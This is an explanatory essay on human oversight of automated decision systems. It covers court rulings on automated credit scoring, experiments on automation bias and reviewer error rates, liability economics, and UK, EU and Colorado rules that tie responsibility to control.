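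A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the company, citing trade secrecy, answered only in general terms. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. This is the first of the four steps, in which a vendor denies making the decision.

The court applied a three-part test. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. They held that the score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score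 was too low.

The judges ruled this way mainly because they thought a narrower reading would leave a gap in the applicant's protection and make the law easy to get around. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she could ask only the lender to explain it, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. SCHUFA knew but would owe her no explanation.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. A company may still make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision. The ruling makes SCHUFA answerable for its part without excusing the lender, but it doesn't settle who pays if the score is wrong.

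"Draws strongly" is also vague, since the court set no threshold. As with Douer and Meyer's measure, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a lender is careful or just copies the score. Courts need evidence of what the lender's staff do, such as how long they take and what else they read.

### Later rulings and the meaning of human involvement

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning outside banking. The country's employment service had planned to use software that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, to help its advisers decide what support to offer. A lower court had allowed this because the advisers would make the final decision. The higher court overturned that ruling because the case depended on how far the score would determine what the advisers did.

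In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how her data had actually been used in an automated credit check. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of the check, which Dun & Bradstreet carried out. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that considers this information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

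Other rulings and guidance set out what a human must do for a decision not to count as fully automated. In guidelines finalised in 2018, before SCHUFA, the EU's data-protection regulators said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. They said the person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture", which requires considering all the relevant data and having the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found it had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

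Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, wrote a version of this standard into its Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and one factor in judging involvement is how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before if companies offer safeguards, so British companies have less reason to pretend that a human made them.

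Under these standards, Cigna's 1.2 seconds would be hard to defend as meaningful involvement. The antibiotic program is a closer case because the doctor has the authority and training to choose another drug. If the doctor usually had time to look at the patient's record, the program's recommendation would still count as advice. If the hospital's schedule made that impossible, a European court could treat the decision as automated despite the doctor's signature, although the GDPR would not apply to an American hospital treating patients in the United States.

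## Whether a responsible human lowers the risk

A human reviewer can make a system safer and still take the blame for its remaining errors. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors, for example, reduces harm but may be held responsible for the rest. In Tempe, an attentive operator could have avoided the crash, so the job had a real safety purpose, but the operator on duty received all of the criminal punishment. Critics of human oversight often claim that human decision-makers relocate accountability instead of reducing harm. A European court in effect finds this in a particular case when it treats a signed decision as automated, because the signature changed who answers for the decision but not the decision itself. Evidence that blame shifts to humans doesn't show whether they reduce harm in general, which requires separate evidence about error rates.

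### Green's argument

Ben Green makes the best-known case that the human often adds little protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that people can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can answer any complaint about its software by pointing to the employee who checks it. If the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee.

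Some of his evidence concerns loss of attention, but people also judge badly when they are paying attention. In an experiment that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, participants used an algorithm's score to help estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants. Their estimates were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was. Seeing the score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

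Green's examples of legitimisation include Detroit, where the police chief said in 2020 that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The department kept using it on the understanding that staff would check the matches. Another example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court reasoned that a judge is "free to rely on portions of the assessment while rejecting other portions", and it required warnings about the score's limits. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a later experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača found that such warnings had limited effects.

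This is good evidence that people seldom improve much on a fairly accurate algorithm, but weaker evidence against having a person review the decisions of a bad one. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires through mailboxes that many never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person reviewed.

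The reviewers may have helped a great deal, even though a process that is wrong 44% of the time is still terrible. Of every 100 accusations the software made alone, 93 were false and seven were true. If the reviewers faced the same mix and kept all the true ones, they must have thrown out about 88 of the 93 false ones to reach a 44% error rate. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the reviewed ones may have been different. After a class-action lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision. A poor reviewer may still be better than none while an agency keeps using a system that bad, though Green could fairly reply that the state should have stopped using MIDAS.

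### What the person is there to do

Green and his opponents can also disagree because they expect different things of the human. Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers rarely explain why they want a person involved, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person is succeeding. They list nine possible roles:

| Role | What the person is there for |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, biased results, and results that don't suit the individual case |
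| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | To spare people from having a machine decide something important about them |
| Accountability | To be the one who is liable or blamed |
| Stand-in | To serve as proof that somebody did something, or to represent human values |
| Friction | To slow the process down |
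| Warm body | To keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | To help users deal with the system |

The corrective and resilience roles are meant to reduce harm directly, and friction can do so too if it leaves time to notice a mistake. The other roles may be fulfilled without preventing any errors. For example, someone refused parole may reasonably want a person to explain why, even if the answer stays the same. But a human presence can also make a bad process look better than it is. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more an AI was involved. An agency could therefore make its decisions seem more legitimate by adding a person who changes nothing, which is close to what Green fears.

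One person often has several roles, which can conflict. A clerk who has to explain decisions to angry applicants has less time to check those decisions. Crootof and colleagues accept that the accountability role can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight imply that an organisation that withholds these still has someone to blame but loses most of the protection that oversight would provide.

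### The arithmetic of checking

A reviewer can also introduce errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, counts oversight as effective only if it reduces harm after including the risks that human intervention adds. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of those errors but also overturns some of the correct decisions:

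| Per 10,000 cases | No reviewer | Reviewer overturns 0.5% of correct decisions | Reviewer overturns 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors that remain | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 49 | 98 |
| Total | 200 (2%) | 189 (1.89%) | 238 (2.38%) |

The more careful reviewer barely reduces the error rate, and the less careful one raises it. Each reviewer approves every final decision and so answers for every remaining error, including the 140 that originated in the system.

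Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more than he or she adds. If the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, and the share of correct decisions wrongly overturned is *w*, this means:

c × e > w × (1 − e), or c > w × (1 − e) / e

When the system errs in 2% of cases, (1 − e) / e is 49. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 0.5% of correct decisions must therefore catch more than 24.5% of the errors to lower the overall error rate, and one who wrongly overturns 1% must catch more than 49%. To halve the overall error rate to 1%, even a reviewer who wrongly overturns only 0.5% of correct decisions must catch 74.5% of the errors.

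The fewer errors a system makes, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. If the system errs in only 0.5% of cases, a reviewer who wrongly overturns 0.5% of correct decisions must catch 99.5% of the system's errors just to offset the ones they introduce. If the system errs in 10% of cases, the same reviewer needs to catch only 4.5% of its errors. This is why a mediocre reviewer could reduce errors in Michigan but increase them when reviewing a good system.

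But some errors do more harm than others. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the reviewer who overturns 1% of correct decisions needs to catch only 4.9% of the errors. An insurer that wrongly pays for an operation loses money, but a patient wrongly refused one may lose much more, so review can be worthwhile even if it increases the number of mistakes. The benefit must also justify the cost. At $2 per case, reviewing 10,000 cases costs $20,000, and the careful reviewer in the table prevents 11 errors, at about $1,800 each. That is cheap for preventing an injury to a patient but expensive for preventing a wrong parking fine.

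The result of one NASA-funded experiment was close to the break-even point. Skitka reports in *Automation* that 80 students performed simulated flight tasks with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that told them what to do. It was right on 88 events, missed six, and gave wrong instructions on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

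Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 3.92 times out of six, although the gauges contradicted them. They did so even though, on average, they thought the aid less reliable than it was. Overall, they still gave more correct responses than students without it, 88.67 against 83.68.

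The aid therefore made people safer but worse at catching what it missed. The students gained much more from the aid than they added to it. A machine that simply followed the aid's instructions would have scored 88, so putting a student in charge added about two-thirds of a point. The students corrected almost half of the aid's 12 failures but lost nearly as many points on events it had got right.

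Newer experiments suggest why catch rates stay low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was only 5 points and not statistically significant. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), both professional tutors and lay participants made wrong tutoring decisions more often when they saw an incorrect AI suggestion than when they saw none, though the tutors were less susceptible overall. Expertise can therefore raise the catch rate, which is a reason to doubt any single estimate of how well humans oversee machines.

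### Who has a reason to buy the safeguard

Moving accountability can also change how much harm occurs, because people spend more to prevent losses they will have to pay for. Suppose a $100 safeguard would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss. The safeguard would cut the expected loss from $1,000 to $500, so anyone liable for the full loss has a good reason to buy it.

Now suppose that only the reviewer can be made to pay, and that she owns $50,000. She can't lose more than that, so her expected loss is $50, and the safeguard would reduce it to $25. She won't spend $100 to save $25, and the company that built the system would save nothing by buying the safeguard. So nobody buys it, even though it is worth five times its price, and if the accident happens, $950,000 of the victim's loss goes uncompensated. Buying the safeguard would make financial sense for the reviewer only if she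 owned more than $200,000. Steven Shavell and John Summers analysed this problem in the 1980s for defendants who could not afford the harm they caused. Reviewers also usually can't change the software, even if they are willing to pay.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, any of them that faces no liability will do too little. With AI agents, a supervisor may be liable for approving the last step while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. The practical burden also falls on the person using the system. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI products come with instructions to double-check results but give users almost no way to do so.

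One reply to this argument is that the reviewer's employer usually has to pay for her mistakes at work, so it has a reason to buy the safeguard even if she doesn't. A hospital that expects to pay for accidents should be willing to pay a vendor up to $500 more for the safer software. Its insurer could charge it less for choosing that software, and reviewers could demand higher wages for risky jobs. If all of this worked perfectly, it would hardly matter whom the law held liable first.

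Each of these pressures can fail. The hospital has to know that the safeguard exists and roughly how well it works. The reviewer's wage demand is weak because fair pay for her $50 risk is only $50. The victim may never have dealt with the vendor. Even an organisation that bears heavy losses may respond slowly if it has already found someone to blame.

The US Navy charged the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with homicide after the ship collided with another in 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. He eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. He had put a new, error-prone steering system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. Control of the steering passed from one station to another, and the notice on the screens was too small for the helmsmen to realise what had happened. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy then committed nearly half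 a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. In 2019, after surveying its crews, it decided to bring back physical controls. The Navy had paid for the damaged ship, so it had a reason to fix the screens, but blaming the captain probably made their flaws easier to overlook.

If the manufacturer pays for everything, a reviewer who loses nothing in an accident has less reason to give the ten seconds of attention that would prevent it. This matters less for drivers, who can die in the crashes they cause, than for people who review other people's claims. It also matters less where an employer can dismiss someone for carelessness. Splitting the bill solves only part of the problem. A company that pays half of the million would still buy the $100 safeguard, which saves it $250, but would refuse a $300 safeguard that is also worth $500. Courts can avoid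 this by making a party pay in full when it skipped a precaution that was worth its price, as long as they can tell which precautions were.

### Whether being answerable makes people check

The case for personal accountability is that people work more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), with students doing a simulated flight task like the one in the NASA report. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than students who answered for nothing. They were more likely to notice events the automated aid had missed and less likely to follow its wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

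The result was less clear with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The instructions may also have added little because all of the pilots already felt answerable for their flying.

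*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task. They had an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if they had been made accountable. This suggests that accountability helps people resist bad advice, at least when bad advice is common. The result is weak evidence about a system that is wrong in 2% of cases, where a reviewer can go a long time without finding an error.

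These experiments support a particular kind of accountability. The students in the 2000 study knew beforehand what they would have to answer for, and they had accurate gauges to check. Decision researchers generally favour making people answer for how they decide, because answering only for results can make people anxious and less thorough. In a moral crumple zone, people are blamed for a result. The threat of blame might frighten the insurance reviewer, but she still couldn't read the whole file in 20 seconds, so the patient would be no safer.

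Accountability may also make reviewers overcautious. Suppose it raises the catch rate in the earlier example from 30% to 50%, but the reviewer, afraid of approving a mistake, now wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions instead of 0.5%. The reviewer catches 100 of the 200 errors but adds 98, leaving 198, more than the 189 before. An experiment that counts only the mistakes people make by relying on the machine would miss the errors reviewers add.

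### When a company pledges that its oversight is real

The pressure can instead fall on the company that sells the oversight. A client who buys an audit written by AI and checked by people can't easily see whether the checkers can still catch a mistake. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) models a provider that proves they can by promising a large payment if the work fails. A provider without capable staff expects to fail more often, so it should be less willing to make that promise. Bauer asks how large a payment courts will enforce, and the danger in the model is that courts set this limit too low.

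The payment has to exceed the client's loss because clients can't always prove that the work failed. Suppose a failure would cost $100,000 and the client could prove it 85% of the time. If the provider's reviewers use the same underlying AI that produced the work, they tend to share its blind spots, which in the theoretical model can lower the chance of proof to 51%. A promise of $100,000 would then be worth only $51,000 on average. To cover the whole loss on average, the provider has to promise about $196,000.

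The provider's money, including its insurance, limits the promise, just as the reviewer with $50,000 could not be made to pay a million. The law on contractual penalties also limits it. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English courts have refused to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping capable human reviewers could count as such an interest, but that courts would recognise it only where these promises work. Whether they work depends in turn on what people expect courts to enforce.

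If *m* is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, the model gives the multiple that courts will enforce on average next:

next m = 1 + λ × F(m)

F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of size m would be large enough to work, and λ is the extra that courts allow when they recognise the interest. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, based on a case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one. The tipping point is then a multiple of 1.77. If people expect a multiple of 2, promises work in about 46% of cases, the average rises to 2.38, and expectations then climb to 4. If people expect 1.5, promises work in only about 1% of cases, the average falls to 1.03, and expectations sink to 1, where courts award only the actual loss. At that level no promise can prove that oversight is real, unless clients can always prove failure. American law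 allows no such extra, so Bauer puts the United States permanently at 1.

A shortage of insurance can push a market past the tipping point. Insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026. If these exclusions leave English providers unable, for long enough, to pay at least 1.77 times a client's loss, courts see no working promises to protect and expectations collapse. In the model, expectations do not recover when the insurance returns, although a brief shortage does no lasting damage. Bauer checked the core logic of this result with the proof assistant Lean.

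The conclusion depends on the proof's assumptions, and those about courts are weak. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised an interest in preserving human oversight, and a ruling against such an interest would remove the tipping point. The figures for England are calibrated from a few sources rather than estimated from data. The model assumes that courts enforce either all of the extra amount or none of it, but real judges could enforce part of it. Companies might also avoid the penalty rules by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment, in which case after a collapse they would only have to redraft their contracts. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, acknowledges these limits.

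The model also assumes that a provider with enough at stake can keep its reviewers capable. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A large enough promise would give a provider a reason to find out how often its reviewers make such mistakes, but the provider would still have to work out how to prevent them.

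## Legal and design rules that match responsibility to control

A pledge to pay for failed oversight binds only the companies that make one. Legislators can set rules for everyone, and a good test of a rule is whether it makes the party that can prevent a harm pay for it. The insurance reviewer with 20 seconds per case could prevent far less harm than the manager who set that limit.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

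Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does well at matching responsibility to control, but only for cars that need no supervision. Ministers can authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road, ready to step in. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, this entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and pay any penalties.

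The person in the driving seat while the system drives is the "user-in-charge". Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person is not criminally liable for how the car drives, except in matters such as unpaid tolls and tampering. They don't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but they must be awake, sober and licensed, and may not use a mobile phone.

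The car can ask the person to take over, which starts a set period called the transition period. Ministers must set rules to ensure, as far as practicable, that anyone who may legally sit there can notice the request and has enough time to take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, signal when the period ends, and remain safe if nobody responds.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 60 mph while its user-in-charge watches a film on the built-in screen. It detects roadworks and gives her ten seconds to take over, during which it will travel 880 feet. Her legal position depends on when the car hits a parked van:

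| When the car hits the van | Can she be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|
| Before the request | No, even though she was watching a film |
| Six seconds after the request, with the system still driving | No |
| Just after she takes the wheel | Not if the crash results from something the car did earlier and she drives as well as a careful, competent driver would |
| Twelve seconds after the request, with no response from her | Yes, unless the crash results from the car's failure to cope safely when nobody takes over |

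The third row deals with a typical moral crumple zone, in which a machine hands over a crash that is already under way.

The company answers for the car's driving, though not for the same offences. The government can fine it, order it to compensate people, or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

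A person who relies on the immunity must prove that the system was driving and that the transition period had not ended. She would need the car's data to do this, but the company probably has it and may withhold it, as Tesla did in *Benavides*.

The Act protects people who supervise weaker systems much less. Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee both had to watch the road, so neither would have been a user-in-charge. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to sell cars that need this supervision to British drivers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" is not one of the eight restricted terms, but a broader offence in the Act covers any marketing likely to mislead people about what a car can do.

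In late July 2026 the immunity did not yet apply to anyone, because ministers cannot authorise a car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. They were consulting on a draft until 9 September. The main part of the Act already operating was a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services, which started in May. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

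### Carmakers that accept liability

Some carmakers have volunteered to pay for damage caused by their automated systems. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, but he was talking about future cars. Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise about a system it was selling, Drive Pilot, which it launched in Germany in 2022. At first, Drive Pilot worked only on suitable motorways in traffic no faster than 60 km/h (37 mph), and the driver had to take over when asked. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses caused by its automated parking system in China.

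The Mercedes and BYD promises match responsibility to control, since the company that designs the system pays for its mistakes. But they cover slow driving and parking, where crashes are likely to cost little. Tesla's Autopilot works at motorway speeds, and in *Benavides* the company argued that the driver alone was to blame.

A carmaker's promise also can't protect a driver from prosecution, just as Uber's settlements did not protect Vasquez.

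### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is meant to equip people to supervise AI systems, but it gives them no immunity. It classes some uses as high-risk, including decisions about jobs, credit and education. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer summarises it, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

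Companies that break these rules risk fines, so those who control the reviewer's working conditions bear some of the cost. But the fines don't compensate victims, and neither article settles who is liable for a particular mistake. The rules could help a reviewer whose employer gave her no training or authority, because she could cite the breach in her defence. They could also hurt a reviewer who has a training certificate and written authority to overrule the system, because these make it look as though she could have prevented the harm. Bauer points out that regulators can check whether someone received training much more easily than whether that person can catch an error.

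These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused a harm involving AI. It covered claims against users as well as makers, so it might have exposed some supervising humans to more lawsuits. The draft left out cases in which an AI had only advised a person who then acted, because the harm could be traced to a human act in the usual way. That reasoning assumes that a system labelled advisory really leaves the decision to the person. The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

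The new Product Liability Directive offers more practical protection. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. It covers software. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link, which the maker must then disprove.

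The most important rule for supervising humans is that a maker owes a victim no less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. Suppose defective software recommends a dangerous dose and a tired doctor approves it. The patient can claim full compensation from the software's maker. The patient then has less reason to sue the doctor but still may, and national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the doctor. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not the financial loss of someone wrongly refused a loan. The SCHUFA ruling may get that person an explanation.

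### Who pays when one party has no money

American states have different rules for dividing compensation between several parties at fault. In one of the cases that Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors, a restaurant owner's AI deleted a neighbour's business records. Suppose the loss is $100,000, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the owner, who has only $10,000, and 30% to the company that deployed the AI. What the neighbour receives depends on the state's rule:

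| Rule | Company pays | Owner pays | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each pays only its own share | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability: either may have to pay everything | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Compromise: only a party with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay everything | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

In the second row, the neighbour could collect the full $100,000 from the company, which could then recover only $10,000 from the owner. Joint and several liability protects victims well and gives a company with money a strong reason to prevent harm. It can also be harsh, because a defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay nearly all the damages.

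Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their mock jurors often shifted an AI's share of the fault to its user. Under this rule, the victim would still receive full compensation if that user had no money. The rule would not help when jurors shift the fault to the victim, whose compensation would still fall. It could also hurt supervising humans, because a slightly careless user with savings might have to pay for a bankrupt deployer. Limiting the rule to companies would avoid that burden on users.

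Another option is to treat an AI system like an employee and add its share of the fault to its deployer's, as the law adds an employee's share to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added these to get 64%, which was above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Three of the mock jurors first gave an AI 15% of the fault for leaking a manuscript and its deployer 40%. Adding these would put the deployer at 55%, above a 51% threshold, and none of the AI's share could move to the user. This would work in a trial only if jurors could assign fault to the AI, which American law does not currently allow.

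### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado law *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. If such a decision unlawfully discriminates against someone, a court must decide how much of the fault lies with the tool's developer and how much with its deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to.

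The law also voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to another company. That removes the "hold harmless" clause, the first of the four steps by which responsibility can reach a doctor, but only in discrimination cases. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies will test their systems more carefully because they can no longer shift this risk by contract. Goodwin also says the law rules out joint and several liability, but the text only provides that the law does not create such liability where existing law does not allow it.

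This division assigns no fault to an employee who reviews decisions, because that person is neither a developer nor a deployer. But the law doesn't make employees immune from other claims.

After an unfavourable decision, people can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's answer. A reviewer with 20 seconds per file could not meet this standard. But companies must offer this review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the law largely exempts health insurers from this duty.

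The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May 2026 that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

### A different standard of care

American courts often judge carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

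B < P × L

Whether failing to read a file is negligent depends on whose burden the court considers. Suppose reading an insurance file takes ten minutes, costs the insurer $8, and would prevent a $50,000 injury in one case out of 2,000. The expected loss from not reading is $25 per file, which exceeds the $8 cost, so the insurer was negligent not to allow the time. The reviewer could have taken the ten minutes only by falling 29 cases behind and risking her job, a much larger burden than $25.

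In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin wants courts to look more closely at the companies that develop and deploy AI. A deployer would be negligent if it gave someone an oversight job without designing the work around human limits. It might have to train staff on how the system fails, or have judges write down their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to keep monitoring the system and report its failures.

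The deployer's duty fits the test well because the deployer decides how much time and training a reviewer gets. The developer's duty could become mere paperwork, since a company might follow every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can supervise. Htin describes following a standard as initial evidence of care, which a victim could presumably rebut, but also as a "safe harbor", which suggests stronger protection. The proposal is a legal argument, so there is no evidence yet of how courts or companies would respond to it.

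### Testing the person and the machine together

Regulators can require tests before a system causes harm, while lawsuits come afterward. Aircraft certification has relied on assumptions about how pilots will respond. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that certification take into account all the alerts pilots would face at once. Similarly, Ben Green proposes that government agencies be required to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt a software system.

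An insurer could do this by planting known errors in files, giving the files to reviewers at the normal pace, and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. Some airport X-ray machines already do part of this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching such images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted errors may therefore keep reviewers more alert by making errors more common. For the same reason, a short test with many planted errors will make reviewers look better than they are in ordinary work.

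### Enough time

A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires cars to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and to stop safely if the driver does not respond. The Department for Transport has not decided whether Britain should set its own minimum takeover time. A draft UN regulation covering a wider range of automated driving sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify the time they allow.

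Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take over, but not all. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers who were asked to take over without any urgency took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers need longer to steer steadily again, around 35 to 40 seconds in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues. A minimum time therefore works best together with the British requirement that the car cope safely if nobody takes over.

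The equivalent for reviewers is a limit on how many cases they handle. US rules limit laboratory staff who examine cervical smears to 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes per slide. At 20 seconds each, the insurer's reviewer gets through 1,440 files in eight hours, but could read only 48 properly in that time. The laboratory rule shows that a limit is workable, but not what the limit for insurance files should be. There is some evidence that volume matters, since people in Anthropic's test blocked far fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 requests. A limit also rightly makes the employer pay for the extra reviewers.

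### The right to refuse

US law protects truck drivers from dismissal if they refuse to drive a vehicle they reasonably believe is dangerous. A similar protection could cover reviewers who refuse to approve cases they lack the time or information to check. It might have helped Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor who said her managers threatened to fire her for working too slowly.

Such a right would give real control to some reviewers who now have only nominal authority, provided they know that something is wrong. The person who approved the strike on the school in Minab may have had no reason to refuse. The right would also make it fairer to blame people who stay silent, because they would risk less by speaking up. There is little direct evidence of how often reviewers would use it, and employers can punish people in ways that are hard to prove.

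### Monitoring and what the records show

Attention monitoring can warn drivers who look away, but its quality matters. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Four months later, after crashes in cars that had received the change, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that the Autopilot users it studied quickly learned to satisfy the warnings while often continuing to do other things. Monitoring also cannot give more time to a reviewer who has only 20 seconds.

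Monitoring can also produce evidence against the worker. Prosecutors could use Uber's footage of Vasquez looking down, although Uber seems never to have used it to correct her. An employer could use a record of a reviewer's eye movements to show that she skipped a page, without mentioning how many pages she had to read.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Many US airlines analyse data from routine flights to find hazards. If the FAA has approved an airline's program, it will not use this data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Organisations that deploy AI could similarly agree to use routine monitoring only to improve working conditions and training. But a complete ban on using records as evidence would be unfair to victims. The footage of Vasquez, for example, was relevant to whether she could have prevented a death.

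A fairer record would also include what the person could see and do. For the reviewer, this means the exact screen, the time allowed, the number of cases waiting and any complaints she made. Colorado requires deployers to keep records showing they followed its law, but the examples it gives are software versions and changes, not what was on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer should also be able to get the record without her employer's permission. Otherwise the company could release the record of the seconds when she looked away and withhold the email in which she asked for more time.
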